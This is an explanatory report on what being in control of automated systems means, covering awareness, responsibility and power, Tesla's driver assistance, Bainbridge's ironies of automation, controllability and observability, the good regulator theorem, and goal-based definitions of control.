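# What it means to be in control of a complex automated system: awareness, responsibility and power

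## Awareness, responsibility and power, and how automation separates them

An automated system is a machine or software that does work a person did or could have done, such as an autopilot, a chemical plant or a car with driver assistance. People stay involved in these systems as designers, operators, supervisors and owners. Engineers, psychologists and philosophers have long disagreed about what it takes for one of these people to be in control. Control is fairly simple without automation. A cyclist knows where her bicycle is heading, can turn it, and is responsible if she rides into someone. Automation often gives this awareness, power and responsibility to different people, or to a machine.

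Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) can steer, brake and change lanes. TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026) describes it as a Level 2 driver-assistance system, which means that the software handles steering and speed while a human supervises. The person behind the wheel is responsible for the vehicle at all times, but Tesla decides what the software can do. In September 2026 Tesla began sending out an update that lets the software switch itself on while the driver is steering by hand, if it detects an imminent collision that emergency braking may not prevent. According to Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving will now overtake manual driving to avoid disaster* (2026), the car can then steer, brake and accelerate around the danger before it prompts the driver to take over again. Owners have some say, because the feature works only if they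 have enabled Full Self-Driving, but Tesla has not published how often it expects the feature to intervene.

A crash in California shows how far automation can separate awareness, responsibility and power. On 13 October 2026 a Tesla drove through a closed stretch of freeway and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring the two officers inside. The driver reportedly told investigators that he was asleep with the software engaged, but Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) notes that investigators have not confirmed this. The California Highway Patrol responded that driver assistance does not relieve drivers of responsibility. If the driver's account is right, the software was steering, Tesla had decided what the software could do, and the driver, who had a duty to watch the road, was asleep.

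### The three elements

Awareness means knowing the present state of a system, how it works and what it is likely to do next. A driver can have one part of this without the others. She may see the road clearly but not know that glare can impair the car's cameras.

Responsibility means either a duty assigned beforehand, or being answerable or to blame afterwards. The word covers so much that it needs a closer look below.

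Power means being able and permitted to change what a system does. Ability is the skill, time, information and tools a person needs to act effectively. Authority is permission to act, which a designer, an organisation or the law can grant. Ability and authority can differ a good deal, and Frank Flemisch and other engineers have based an account of control on the difference. *Meaningful human control* (2021) gives the example of a driver who has final authority over a fully autonomous car but has lost track of the situation, or whose skill has faded because she seldom drives. She is allowed to take over at any moment but may do it badly. The opposite case is a technician who knows exactly how to restart a stalled lift but is not allowed to.

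The elements overlap somewhat. Information is part of ability, so a driver who loses awareness also loses some of her power.

### Four kinds of responsibility

"The driver is responsible" can mean several things, and people who argue about automated cars often shift between these meanings. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the senses of "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O", starting from a classification by the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. In the most general sense, A was a cause of O, though not necessarily the only or main one, as when a storm is responsible for a shipwreck. The other senses apply to people and institutions, and these are the ones that matter for control.

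Porter and colleagues use the term role-responsibility for an assigned duty, meaning the tasks and the moral or legal obligations that come with a role. The driver has this duty before anything goes wrong. By their criteria, a duty is reasonable if it is clear, suits the context, does not conflict with the person's other duties, and is achievable with the person's capabilities and support. They give instant human takeover of an autonomous vehicle as an example of a duty that is not achievable.

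Answerability, which Porter and colleagues call "moral attributability", is responsibility for something that has already happened. A person is answerable for an outcome when it is reasonable to ask for her reasons. She must have been a cause of the outcome and have been able, in practice, to choose not to cause it (the control condition). She must also not have acted in ignorance, and must have been reasonably able to foresee the consequences (the knowledge condition). This kind of responsibility therefore requires both power and awareness, and a person who loses enough of either is no longer answerable.

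Blame, which they call "moral accountability," requires that a person be answerable and also have fallen short of a moral duty or of the care that people generally owe one another. A driver who swerves to avoid a child and dents a parked car is answerable for the dent, but nobody should resent her for it.

Legal liability has its own rules. In a common-law negligence case, the claimant must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused harm within the scope of that duty. An employer may be liable for an employee's wrongdoing even if the employer did nothing wrong. On this framework, AI systems can have tasks but no moral or legal duties, and they cannot be blameworthy or liable.

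The Highway Patrol's reminder of drivers' duty therefore doesn't establish whether a particular driver could have prevented a particular crash. A driver who dozes off after setting out exhausted and one who is awake but gets only a second's warning both had the duty to supervise. The exhausted driver could have foreseen trouble and stayed at home, so there is a good case for holding him answerable and probably for blaming him. The driver who was awake may not meet the control condition at all, whatever a court decides about liability.

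*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) states that people can be assigned responsibility only if they are able to control a system and its consequences, and that they may no longer have enough control over advanced automation. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when nobody seems to meet the conditions for responsibility. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), a study of partially automated driving, points out that drivers must stay constantly attentive even though they do less of the driving. It adds that partial automation can weaken their sense of responsibility for what the car does, while the law still holds them accountable.

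### The control loop and supervisory control

A control loop is a repeated cycle of sensing a process, choosing an action, acting, and sensing the result. A thermostat, for example, measures a room's temperature, compares it with the setting, switches the heating on or off, and measures again. The last step matters most because it lets the controller correct an action that did too much or too little. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) call the three functions sensing, decision-making and intervention. They trace the idea to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who in 1948 described control as the use of communication and feedback to regulate a system's behaviour towards a goal. A driver in an ordinary car repeats this loop herself many times a minute as she watches the lane and steers.

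In supervisory control, a machine closes that loop and a human watches over it. The machine may run continuously while the supervisor checks on it and adjusts it when necessary, or it may carry out an instruction, report back and wait for the next. This arrangement is useful to engineers because fast corrections happen at the machine, so a delay between the machine and a distant operator does little harm. Designers can also automate a task bit by bit and leave the unsolved parts to the supervisor. Humans and machines can also share a task in ways that are not supervisory in this sense. Research on partially automated driving examines two modes. In "traded" control, the human intervenes only when necessary. In "haptic shared" control, the driver continuously corrects the automation and so never fully leaves the loop.

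### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Leaving the unsolved parts to the supervisor causes problems, even though it sounds sensible. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about process plants, with some examples from aircraft. She used "irony" to mean a combination of circumstances whose result is the opposite of what one might expect.

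She starts with the designer, who may see the operator as unreliable and inefficient and so try to remove him. But the designer's own errors can be a major source of operating problems. The operator still has to do whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection of tasks with little support for any of them. He has to monitor the automatic system and, when it goes wrong, either call someone more experienced or take over himself.

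Taking over from an automated system requires manual skill, which fades without practice. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, making the output swing back and forth. Without practice, operators lose in particular their sense of how strongly to act and when, so a formerly experienced operator may be an inexperienced one after a long spell of monitoring. When the output starts to swing, he will also find it hard to tell whether the plant or his own handling is at fault. He usually has to take over because something is already wrong, when he needs more skill and a lighter workload than average.

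Knowledge fades in a similar way. People recall more easily what they use often, and an operator learns how a plant behaves mostly by acting on it and seeing what happens. Classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Bainbridge reported a worry that the first automated plants depended on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Operators also need to know what the process is doing at the moment they take over. Manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this, but someone who has to take over at once cannot.

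Operators are left to monitor the system. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Automatic alarms are therefore needed, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators also cannot check the computer's decisions as it makes them, because it was installed to work faster and take more into account than they can. At most they can judge whether the decisions look acceptable, and if the designers chose the computer because human judgement was inadequate, operators have no sound basis for that either. Bainbridge called this kind of monitoring an "impossible task".

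Automation of this kind leaves the operator's duty and authority unchanged but gradually reduces their awareness and ability. Lisanne Bainbridge thought this was one of the worst types of job, because it is boring but responsible and gives the operator no opportunity to acquire or maintain the qualities the responsibility demands. At one plant she knew of, managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual.

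She suggested that operators could control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on simulators, although nobody can simulate an unknown fault. She also thought automatic systems should fail obviously rather than hide a developing problem by compensating for it. If a human has to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them by methods and at a speed that the human can follow, even if that is less efficient. She relied on automatic response for failures that unfold within seconds. Where that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the plant should not be built. The systems that work best, and so rarely need human intervention, may require the most spending on training.

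Much of this rests on argument and a few studies, and some of it may not apply outside the control room. The half-hour limit, for instance, concerns a display on which almost nothing happens, unlike a busy motorway. The reasoning about lost practice is easier to apply elsewhere, because it depends only on how rarely the human acts.

Later reviewers have mostly agreed with Bainbridge. *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) uses case studies from three domains to identify where the ironies persist. In *Ironies of Automation*, a 2017 tribute, the retired accident investigator Strauch judged the problems unresolved and counted 1,800 scholarly works that had cited Bainbridge by November 2016. That count measures her influence, but an experiment he cites by Wickens and Kessel is better evidence for her argument. Operators in the experiment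 detected failures better while controlling a system by hand than while monitoring an automatic one.

Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, identify an assumption that Bainbridge did not address explicitly. This "substitution principle" holds that a machine can replace a person in one part of a job without changing the rest. They reject it for any system whose parts interact. They also discuss the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in which software took over and put the aircraft into a dive. Pilots and airlines had never learned that this software existed. Unlike Bainbridge's operator, who gradually loses awareness through lack of use, these pilots never had the chance to acquire it.

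### How the three come apart

Cars and cockpits are only the dramatic cases. The same separations turn up in ordinary life:

| What someone has | What is missing | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Awareness | A driver with a duty to supervise reads her messages while the software steers. |
| Responsibility and authority | Ability | A driver who has let the car do the winter driving for years has to take the wheel on an icy bend. |
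| Responsibility | Authority | A shop manager answers to customers for prices that head office's software sets and that she may not change. |
| Awareness | Power | A passenger on a driverless train sees that it is about to miss her stop and has no way to halt it. |
| Power | Awareness | A father turns off the heating at home from his phone, not knowing that his daughter is in. |
| Power | Responsibility | Any shopper can press the stop button on an escalator, and none of them has a duty to watch it. |

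This report uses awareness, responsibility and power to compare authors who use other terms, such as feedback, goals or reasons, so the set of three should not be attributed to them. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) has a similar set. It describes three obstacles to accountability: responsibility spread over many people, automation accepted under outside pressure, and automation accepted in ignorance. These correspond loosely to problems with responsibility, power and awareness, but the paper treats only the second and third as a lack of meaningful control.

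There are five accounts of what it means to be in control. In one, it means having a working feedback loop, in which a controller acts on a process and adjusts its actions based on the results. Chin and colleagues define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Researchers on joint cognitive systems treat people and machines as one unit that pursues a goal, and attribute control to that unit. For another group of engineers, being in control means that nobody has more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. Philosophers of meaningful human control require that a system respond to human reasons and that people be able to trace its behavior to a suitable person.

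Three questions remain in dispute. The first is whether a supervisor who rarely acts can stay aware enough to be in control. The second is whether anyone can be responsible for what they did not control. The third is whether one person must have all three of awareness, responsibility and power, or whether an organisation can divide them among many people and still be in control.

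## Control as a working feedback loop

In engineering, a controller is in control of a process when its feedback loop keeps the process within set limits. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) define this precisely in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. They begin with a "good set" of states, such as all those in which a room is between 19 and 25 °C. A controller regulates the room if the good set contains some group of states that the controller and room together never leave once they are in it. The starting state therefore matters. A driver heading for a wall ten metres away at 150 km/h has already lost control of the car, even though it is still undamaged, because she can no longer prevent the crash.

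This account has several strengths. Anyone can test it by watching what happens to the process, and it applies equally to a person, a piece of software or a government department. It also helps an engineer find a fault, because a loop has only a few parts: a sensor, a controller, the process, and an actuator, which is the valve, motor or brake through which the controller acts. Finally, it separates control from activity, since a supervisor who reads displays and fills in logs all night is not in control if nothing she does affects the plant.

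When a feedback loop fails, the cause is usually delay. In *Engineering a Safer World*, a book on preventing accidents in complex systems, Nancy Leveson (2011) distinguishes three kinds. An actuator may be slow to respond to a command, the process may be slow to respond to the actuator, and the sensor may report only at intervals. At least one of these delays is involved when someone turns up the heat in a shower, feels no change, turns it up again and is then scalded.

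Even a fast feedback loop can correct an error only after it occurs. For this reason, the engineer Roger Conant and the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, who helped found cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), considered feedback an inferior method. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970), they give the example of a cow in a stream of icy air. If its blood cools, its brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat. Ordinarily, though, the skin senses the cold first, and the body responds before the blood cools. Engineers call acting in advance like this feedforward, and Leveson recommends it where feedback arrives too late. A controller that uses feedforward still needs feedback to correct unforeseen problems.

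### The four conditions of control

Leveson lists four conditions for controlling a process and credits them to Ashby's 1956 book *An Introduction to Cybernetics*. The example below adapts her study of a town's water supply in Ontario.

| Condition | What the controller needs | The operator of a town waterworks | Nearest element |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Something to achieve or maintain | Keep harmful bacteria out of the tap water | Responsibility, as an assigned duty |
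| Action | A way to affect the state of the process | Add chlorine, or shut down a well | Power |
| Observability | A way to find out the state of the process | Measure the leftover chlorine, which is quick, or send samples to a laboratory, which is slower and more accurate | Awareness |
| Model | A picture of the process and how it changes | Know that rain can wash manure into one of the wells | Awareness |

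The match in the last column is loosest for the goal. In a control loop, a goal is only a target value, and a machine can have one without having a duty to anyone. A person can also have a duty without pursuing the goal, like a driver asleep at the wheel. Leveson comes closer to duty when she writes about organisations, where a controller's goals are the safety constraints it has to enforce. She wants designers to give every component the responsibility, authority and accountability that suit its role.

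The action condition covers ability but not authority, so the technician who is not allowed to restart the lift still satisfies it. The condition is also weak because it requires only that the controller affect the process, so a passenger who affects a ferry by leaning over the side would satisfy it too.

An operator who has excellent gauges but isn't looking at them has observability without awareness, because she could find out the state of the process but doesn't know it. The model condition is closer to awareness, because a process model contains the current state of the process, how its variables relate and how it can change. But an operator also uses her model to choose what to do, so it is part of her ability too.

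### Steering without seeing, and seeing without steering

Around 1960 the engineer Rudolf Kalman introduced two mathematical properties that separate power from awareness. A process is controllable if inputs can take it from any state to any other. It is observable if a record of its inputs and measurements is enough to work out its starting state.

Take a process with two variables, x1 and x2, each of which shows how far some quantity is from its target. Zero is therefore perfect. At each step the controller chooses an input u, and the process changes like this:

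- x1 next = x1 + u
- x2 next = 2·x2 + u

If the controller does nothing, x1 stays where it is and x2 doubles. The controller has a gauge for x1 and none for x2.

It can steer both variables with its single input. If x1 starts at 3 and x2 at 1, an input of −1 followed by an input of −2 takes x1 from 3 to 2 to 0, while x2 stays at 1 and then drops to 0. In general, the inputs x1 − 4·x2 and then 4·x2 − 2·x1, using the starting values, bring both variables to zero in two steps. This works because the effect of an input carries over from one step to the next differently in each variable.

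The recipe requires the value of x2, but the gauge does not show it. Suppose the controller assumes x2 starts at 1 when the true value is 2. It gives the same inputs, and x2 goes from 2 to 3 to 4. The gauge reads 3, 2 and 0, exactly as it did when the recipe worked. If the controller now sets its inputs to zero, x2 goes to 8, 16 and 32 while the gauge stays at zero. No choice of inputs can close the gap between the true and assumed values of x2, because each input shifts both by the same amount, and the gap doubles at every step. An initial error of one thousandth exceeds one after ten steps. A controller that knew the starting value exactly could calculate x2 without a gauge, but real controllers rarely have such exact knowledge.

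Now reverse the case. The controller has gauges for both variables, but its input no longer reaches x2:

- x1 next = x1 + u
- x2 next = 2·x2

x2 starts at 1 and grows to 2, 4, 8 and 16. The controller can observe this growth but cannot affect it, like the passenger on the driverless train.

Engineers can check for both problems without running the process. They describe it with three sets of numbers, A, B and C. A describes how the variables change on their own, here by multiplying x1 by 1 and x2 by 2. B gives the immediate effect of the input on each variable, and AB gives the effect that remains one step later. C describes what the gauges show, and CA what they will show one step later, in terms of the present state. The rank of a set of rows or columns is the number of independent directions in it, so (1, 1) and (1, 2) together have rank 2, while (1, 0) and (1, 0) have rank 1. A process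 with two variables is controllable if B and AB together have rank 2, and observable if C and CA together have rank 2.

| Process | B and AB | Rank | C and CA | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input moves both variables, gauge for x1 only | (1, 1) and (1, 2) | 2: controllable | (1, 0) and (1, 0) | 1: not observable |
| Input moves x1 only, gauges for both | (1, 0) and (1, 0) | 1: not controllable | (1, 0) and (0, 1), from C alone | 2: observable |

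For a process with n variables, the tests continue with AAB and CAA, up to n − 1 factors of A, and each matrix must have rank n. The controllability test uses only A and B, and the observability test uses only A and C. A designer can therefore give a controller all the power it needs but none of the awareness, or the reverse.

The tests show what is possible in principle for processes that follow simple proportional rules like these. They allow inputs of any size and don't consider who has permission to use them. Suppose u must lie between −1 and 1 in the original example. Once x2 is above 1, even the strongest correction is too weak, and x2 climbs from 1.5 to 2, 3 and 5. The process still passes the controllability test. Failing a test may also be harmless. If x2 halved at each step instead of doubling, the process would be just as unobservable, but a mistake about x2 would shrink by itself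 instead of growing.

### Having enough different responses

A controller also needs enough different actions to choose from. Ashby's law of requisite variety, from the 1956 book, quantifies this requirement. Variety means the number of distinct states something can be in.

Suppose a shower's incoming water can be anywhere from 0 to 7 degrees too cold, in whole degrees, which makes eight possible disturbances. The heater has two settings, off and one that adds 4 degrees. If the bather turns it on only when the water is at least 4 degrees too cold, the water comes out 0, 1, 2 or 3 degrees too cold, which makes four outcomes. No policy gives fewer, because at least one setting has to deal with four or more disturbances, and each of those leads to a different outcome. In general, there are at least as many outcomes as the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses, so getting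 down to one outcome here would take eight settings.

The law assumes that the controller gives one response to each disturbance, and that under any one response different disturbances lead to different outcomes. The second assumption often fails in useful ways. If the water passes through a large tank on its way to the shower, the tank evens out differences in temperature, and the heater has less to correct. An emergency stop button also works because different disturbances can lead to the same outcome. It gives a supervisor only two responses, but whatever has gone wrong with an escalator, pressing the button stops it. An aircraft in flight has no such button, and stopping a car suddenly on a motorway can have many different outcomes.

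Counting outcomes also doesn't show whether they are good. A bather who doesn't mind water 3 degrees too cold is in control with the two-setting heater, since every outcome is within her limits. A heater with eight settings that add between 20 and 27 degrees could hold the water at a constant temperature that scalds everybody. Requisite variety is therefore a minimum requirement for power, and only where its assumptions hold. Chin and colleagues also draw on the law in their account of control as reaching goals.

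### Whether a good regulator has to be a model

Conant and Ashby's title makes a strong claim about the model condition. In the paper, a system meets disturbances, a regulator responds, and the two together produce an outcome. In one example, a hunter shoots at a pheasant. The bird's angle, the wind and the light all vary, and the hunter's brain has to adjust so that the shot still hits.

In their proof, Conant and Ashby count regulation as successful when the entropy of the outcomes is as low as possible. Entropy measures how unpredictable the outcomes are. Two equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 1 bit. If one of them has a 75 per cent chance, the entropy falls to about 0.81 bits, and if one is certain, it is zero. This is an odd measure of success, because a boiler that holds a house at exactly 5 °C all winter gets a perfect score even though the house is too cold.

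The theorem is that the simplest of the best regulators always gives the same response to the same state of the system. Suppose a regulator sometimes responds to a given state in one way and sometimes in another, and the two responses lead to different outcomes. Always using the response that leads to whichever outcome is more common overall would make the outcomes more lopsided and lower their entropy, so the original regulator was not one of the best. Every response that one of the best regulators gives to a particular state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and the regulator needs only one of them. Conant and Ashby call a regulator that follows a rule assigning one response to each state a model of the system. They concede that other regulators can do equally well without being models, but call those "unnecessarily complex". They conclude that anyone designing a regulator must make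 a model, and that a brain, in so far as it is a successful and efficient regulator, must learn by forming models of its environment.

The proof of the good regulator theorem does not support so strong a claim. John Wentworth, in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), suggests that the original paper's title and summary may be "the most misleading" he has seen in mathematics. He objects partly that the proof gives the regulator perfect knowledge of the system's state, which is what a model would help it work out. He also objects that the definition lets almost anything count as a model. A regulator qualifies if it merely copies the system's state to its output, or if it does the same thing whatever happens, since that too is a rule with one response for each state. Later work has mostly supported the critics. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) repeats the complaint about loose definitions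 and adds that the proof does not clearly establish the paper's main claim.

Wentworth also identifies conditions under which a regulator does need an internal model. It must make the best possible decisions. It must receive its information in stages, so that it has to store some for later, and it must store as little as it can. The later information must determine which of many problems the regulator faces, and these must be varied enough that any difference in what it knew about the system could matter to at least one of them. He proves that under these conditions the stored information amounts to exactly what the regulator has learned about the state of the system, including how uncertain that knowledge is.

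An operator writing a short handover note does not know which fault the next shift will face, so the best short note is an accurate account of what she knows about the plant. A thermostat handles the same problem every time and needs almost no model of what it controls. This suggests that human supervisors need good models more than most controllers do, because designers leave them the problems that nobody could specify beforehand.

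Virgo and colleagues repair the theorem differently. They prove that an observer can interpret every good regulator, in the sense given at the start of this section, as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as readings arrive. A belief here is a set of states that the environment might be in. The observer matches each controller state with all the environment states that can occur alongside it while regulation is working. When a thermostat's heater is on, for example, the belief might be that the room is between 19 and 22 °C. Unlike the 1970 theorem, this result covers regulators that cannot fully observe their environment.

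However, the model may be trivial. A doorstop counts as a good regulator because it holds a door open, but it has only one state, and the belief attributed to it never changes. A detective, at the other extreme, eliminates suspects as clues come in. Virgo and colleagues therefore reject Conant and Ashby's advice that designers must always start by building a model. They also argue that the model depends partly on the observer, a view that *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) adopts when it applies their theorem.

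So mathematics gives only weak support to the claim that every controller must be or contain a model. In Leveson's version of the claim, the model can be as simple as a thermostat's, which may contain only the current temperature, the setting and a few rules. Her main evidence that models matter comes from accidents.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

In December 1999 NASA lost its Mars Polar Lander during descent. According to Leveson, the landing legs produced spurious signals when they unfolded, as expected. The software engineers had learned that such signals would mean touchdown, so they wrote software that responded by shutting down the engines, which it did while the spacecraft was still in the air. Making the legs or the software more reliable would not have prevented the crash, because both did what their specifications required. The designers had not considered how the two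 would interact.

Leveson calls this a component interaction accident, and she attributes most such accidents to a controller's model of the process no longer matching the process itself. The lander's software held a value meaning "landed" when the lander had not landed. A controller with a false model can do harm in four ways. It can give an unsafe command, omit a necessary one, give the right one too early or too late, or apply it for too short or too long a time.

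When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized in 1987, the controller was a human, the captain. The ship left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with her bow doors open. The crew member who should have closed them was asleep in his cabin, and the first officer, who normally stayed to check, had gone back to the wheelhouse to keep the ship on schedule. The captain could not see the doors from the wheelhouse and had no indicator light for them. He assumed they were shut. He had a duty to sail safely and full power to stay in port, but the observability condition failed, so his model was wrong. This is a less pure case than the lander because a crew member also failed to do his job, but an indicator light would still have shown the captain that the doors were open.

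Models can be wrong for several reasons. Some are wrong from the beginning. Before a typing error in a data tape caused the loss of a Milstar military satellite, each group of developers thought another group was testing the software with the real tape, but none was. Other models become wrong because the controller misreads its feedback. On the maiden flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, the control software treated an error message as data about the rocket's orientation and swung the engine nozzles in response. A model can also become outdated. Engineers assessed the hazards of early pacemakers assuming the patient would be an adult lying quietly while a doctor programmed the device, but doctors later began implanting them in children.

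The problem is harder with two controllers, because their models must match each other as well as the process. Leveson mentions pilots who thought the automation was holding the aircraft's speed when it had switched to a descent mode. A Tesla driver who does not notice that the software has switched itself on to avoid a collision could be similarly mistaken about who is steering.

People rarely crash on purpose, so investigators can describe almost any accident as the result of a mismatched model, in which somebody believed something false. The diagnosis is useful when it identifies a particular missing signal or untested assumption. Leveson turns it into STPA, a method for finding such flaws in advance, and applies it to whole layers of controllers above the machine.

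### Controllers that need a model of themselves

The discussion so far has treated the controller as separate from the process. Hollnagel and Lind (1982), in *Self-Reference as a Problem in the Control of Complex Systems*, show that this separation can be hard to maintain. The standard picture divides a system into a process, an environment that disturbs it and a controller, but this division depends on knowing the controller's goal. Without a known goal, they argue, we can't tell the controller from the process and could describe both equally well as a single system.

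The division is even harder to make in an automated plant, because the process that the operator supervises itself contains automatic controllers. Hollnagel and Lind add that the design of every machine contains an "image" of its user. A guitar presupposes five fingers on each hand, and a traffic light presupposes someone who can tell the colours apart and follow a rule. They thought that very complex machines would need an image of the operator as a thinking being with her own picture of the machine. Her picture would then include the machine's picture of her. They conclude that a controller in such a system needs a model of itself as well as of its environment.

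The two-variable example gives a simple reason to agree. In the version where the input does not reach x2, suppose a single gauge showing the sum of x1 and x2 replaces the two gauges. The total rises at each step by x2 plus the controller's own input, so the controller can still work out x2 by subtracting its input from the change. If x1 is 3 and x2 is 1, the gauge reads 4. After an input of 2 it reads 7, and the change of 3 less the input of 2 gives the correct value of 1. But suppose an automatic system also adds an input of 1 without the controller's knowledge. The gauge now reads 8, and the controller concludes that x2 was 2, twice its true value. The gauge works and the controller's picture of the process is correct, so the error comes only from not knowing about the automatic system's input.

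Bainbridge's out-of-practice operator is unsure whether the plant or his own handling is at fault. People who share control with automation need to follow both its actions and their own, or they lose track of what the process is doing.

### The thermostat objection

A thermostat fully meets the engineering account of control because it has a goal, acts, senses, and has as much of a model as the job requires. But nobody would hold it answerable for a cold house. If being in control includes being answerable for what happens, it requires more than a working feedback loop.

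Leveson replies that blame is "not an engineering concept" but a legal or moral one. She wants to know why accidents happen so that engineers can prevent the next one, and she thinks looking for a culprit gets in the way. Investigators tend to stop once they have found somebody to blame. In the studies she cites, senior people tended to blame workers, while people lower down tended to blame the organisation. Witnesses also become less open when they expect punishment. After contaminated water sickened people in the Ontario town of Walkerton in 2000, government representatives argued that the cause was simply the conduct of two brothers at the local waterworks. The official inquiry rejected this and recommended stricter regulation, better standards and compulsory training for operators.

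This is a good reason to keep blame out of accident investigation, but control and answerability are still connected. In Porter and colleagues' framework, answerability depends on choice and foresight, and the action, observability and model conditions directly affect both. Whether the *Herald*'s captain had an indicator light is an engineering fact, but anyone judging him needs to know it. The engineering account can therefore supply much of the evidence for a judgement of responsibility, but it isn't enough to settle that judgement.

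The feedback-loop account has more trouble with the goal. Hollnagel and Lind say that a thermostat responds to feedback but "does not consider it", because it cannot change the rules by which it responds. Somebody else chose the temperature. Virgo and colleagues also treat the good set as something an observer brings to the system, and accept that another observer might bring a different one. Suppose a hospital manager sets the heating to 12 °C to save money, and it holds the wards at that temperature all winter. The heating is in control by the manager's standard but not by the patients', and the account does not determine whose standard counts.

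## Control as the ability to set goals and reach them

The manager who sets a hospital's heating to 12 °C chooses the temperature, which a thermostat cannot do. Chin and colleagues include that choice in their definition of control, which is the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. A goal is a state of the world, or a range of states, that somebody wants.

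Chin and colleagues wanted a definition that also covers people with no valves or motors to operate, such as a teacher in charge of a class or a party in government. They also complain that writers on losing control of AI often fail to establish what control is, though some do define it. In the 2021 survey *Impossibility Results in AI*, for example, system A controls system B if A can influence B so as to bring about the states A desires. The newer definition concerns the ability to set goals and reach them, rather than control over some other thing. Chin and colleagues give the example of a farmer who has plenty of influence over his fields and a great harvest, but still goes hungry because he can't cook.

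The newer definition also includes setting goals, which matters when a machine sets them. The survey borrows four kinds of control from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Under explicit control, a machine follows a person's instructions literally. Under implicit control, it applies some common sense to them, and under aligned control, it works out what the person meant. Under delegated control, it decides for itself what would be best for the person in the long run. A woman whose software chose all her meals and appointments might do very well, but by Chin and colleagues' definition she would no longer control them, because she would not be setting the goals. She would still have control at a higher level if she could cancel the arrangement whenever she liked.

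### What the definition rules out

Travelling faster than light is not a plausibly attainable goal. Winning the lottery without cheating is physically possible, but nobody can do it reliably, so a winner gets what she wanted without having controlled the outcome. If humanity adopted the goal of having the sun rise every day, it would always succeed. Chin and colleagues call such a goal a foregone conclusion, because people would reach it by doing nothing.

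The sunrise example is awkward for supervisors because it implies that the operator of an automated plant can claim control only where she would have caught a fault that the equipment would have missed. If the plant runs well all night, its output would have stayed within limits even if she had been asleep. The company can still claim control, because it chose and installed the equipment that the output depends on.

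Chin and colleagues leave it to whoever sets the goal, and to the context, to determine how likely success must be to count as "plausible" or "reliable". Engineers may want equipment to work 95 per cent of the time, while a traveller may want to arrive unless something extraordinary happens. A moon landing, implausible for most of history, had become plausible by the middle of the twentieth century.

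This flexibility lets the definition cover both heaters and governments, but it also means the definition can't settle a dispute. Suppose a driver-assistance system crashes on one trip in 10,000. An owner who makes two trips a day would expect a crash about once in 14 years, and might call that reliable. A regulator overseeing a million trips a day would expect a hundred crashes daily and disagree. Both are applying the definition correctly, and they can use it to see that they disagree about a threshold, but they need some other basis for choosing that threshold.

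The definition can also be too broad. Chin and colleagues suggest that Google DeepMind can be said to be in control because it is making meaningful progress towards artificial general intelligence, a goal whose definition they admit is contested. But a company can make progress for years towards a goal it never reaches, so progress does not show that it can reliably achieve the goal.

### Who sets the goal and what pursues it

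Chin and colleagues use "entity" for whatever sets goals and "system" for whatever the entity uses to reach them. A person who turns the dial on a thermostat is an entity, and the thermostat and heater are her system. So the thermostat is not in control on this account, although it met every condition of the feedback-loop account.

An entity can also be part of its own system. A teacher sets goals for her class, and her own personality and beliefs affect how well the class reaches them. The United States set the goal of putting a man on the moon, then used much of its own government and up to 400,000 workers to do it.

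A system can also contain entities with goals of their own. A delivery company, for example, can't simply rewrite its drivers' goals, so it has to influence the drivers through constraints and incentives, such as a bonus for reaching a delivery target.

Some entities are hard to identify, such as the field of mathematics. Nobody formally gave it the goal of discovering mathematical truths, but Chin and colleagues think an observer can infer that goal from what mathematicians do. They treat AI the same way, so an AI system can be an entity if its behaviour is sufficiently goal-directed, whether or not it is conscious. This makes the boundary between entities and systems rather unclear, because an observer could also infer a goal from a thermostat's behaviour, and behaviour alone may not show whether something set its own goal or was given it.

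### The four aspects of control and how they fail

An entity first has to be able to set goals and change them. Chin and colleagues arrange goals in levels, with ideals at the top and strategic, tactical and operational goals below. A tourist stuck in traffic on the way to the airport can try another route, book a later flight or, if the weather at the destination is dangerous, cancel the trip. Each time, she gives up a lower goal to protect a higher one. If she insists on her planned route, she may lose the whole holiday.

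A person in a coma cannot set goals, and a deadlocked parliament may be unable to set them on a particular subject. People can also replace a good goal with a worse one. Chin and colleagues cite reports that this happened in psychology, where researchers drifted from trying to publish good work to trying to publish as much as possible. This led to a crisis over findings that other researchers could not reproduce.

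The entity's system also needs a working control loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention, any of which can fail while the others work. In the 1986 launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*, the sensing worked but the decision-making failed. Engineers had correctly identified the risk that the shuttle's rubber O-ring seals would fail in the cold, but NASA's managers were under pressure to keep to a schedule and launched on a very cold morning anyway. A seal failed, and everyone on board died.

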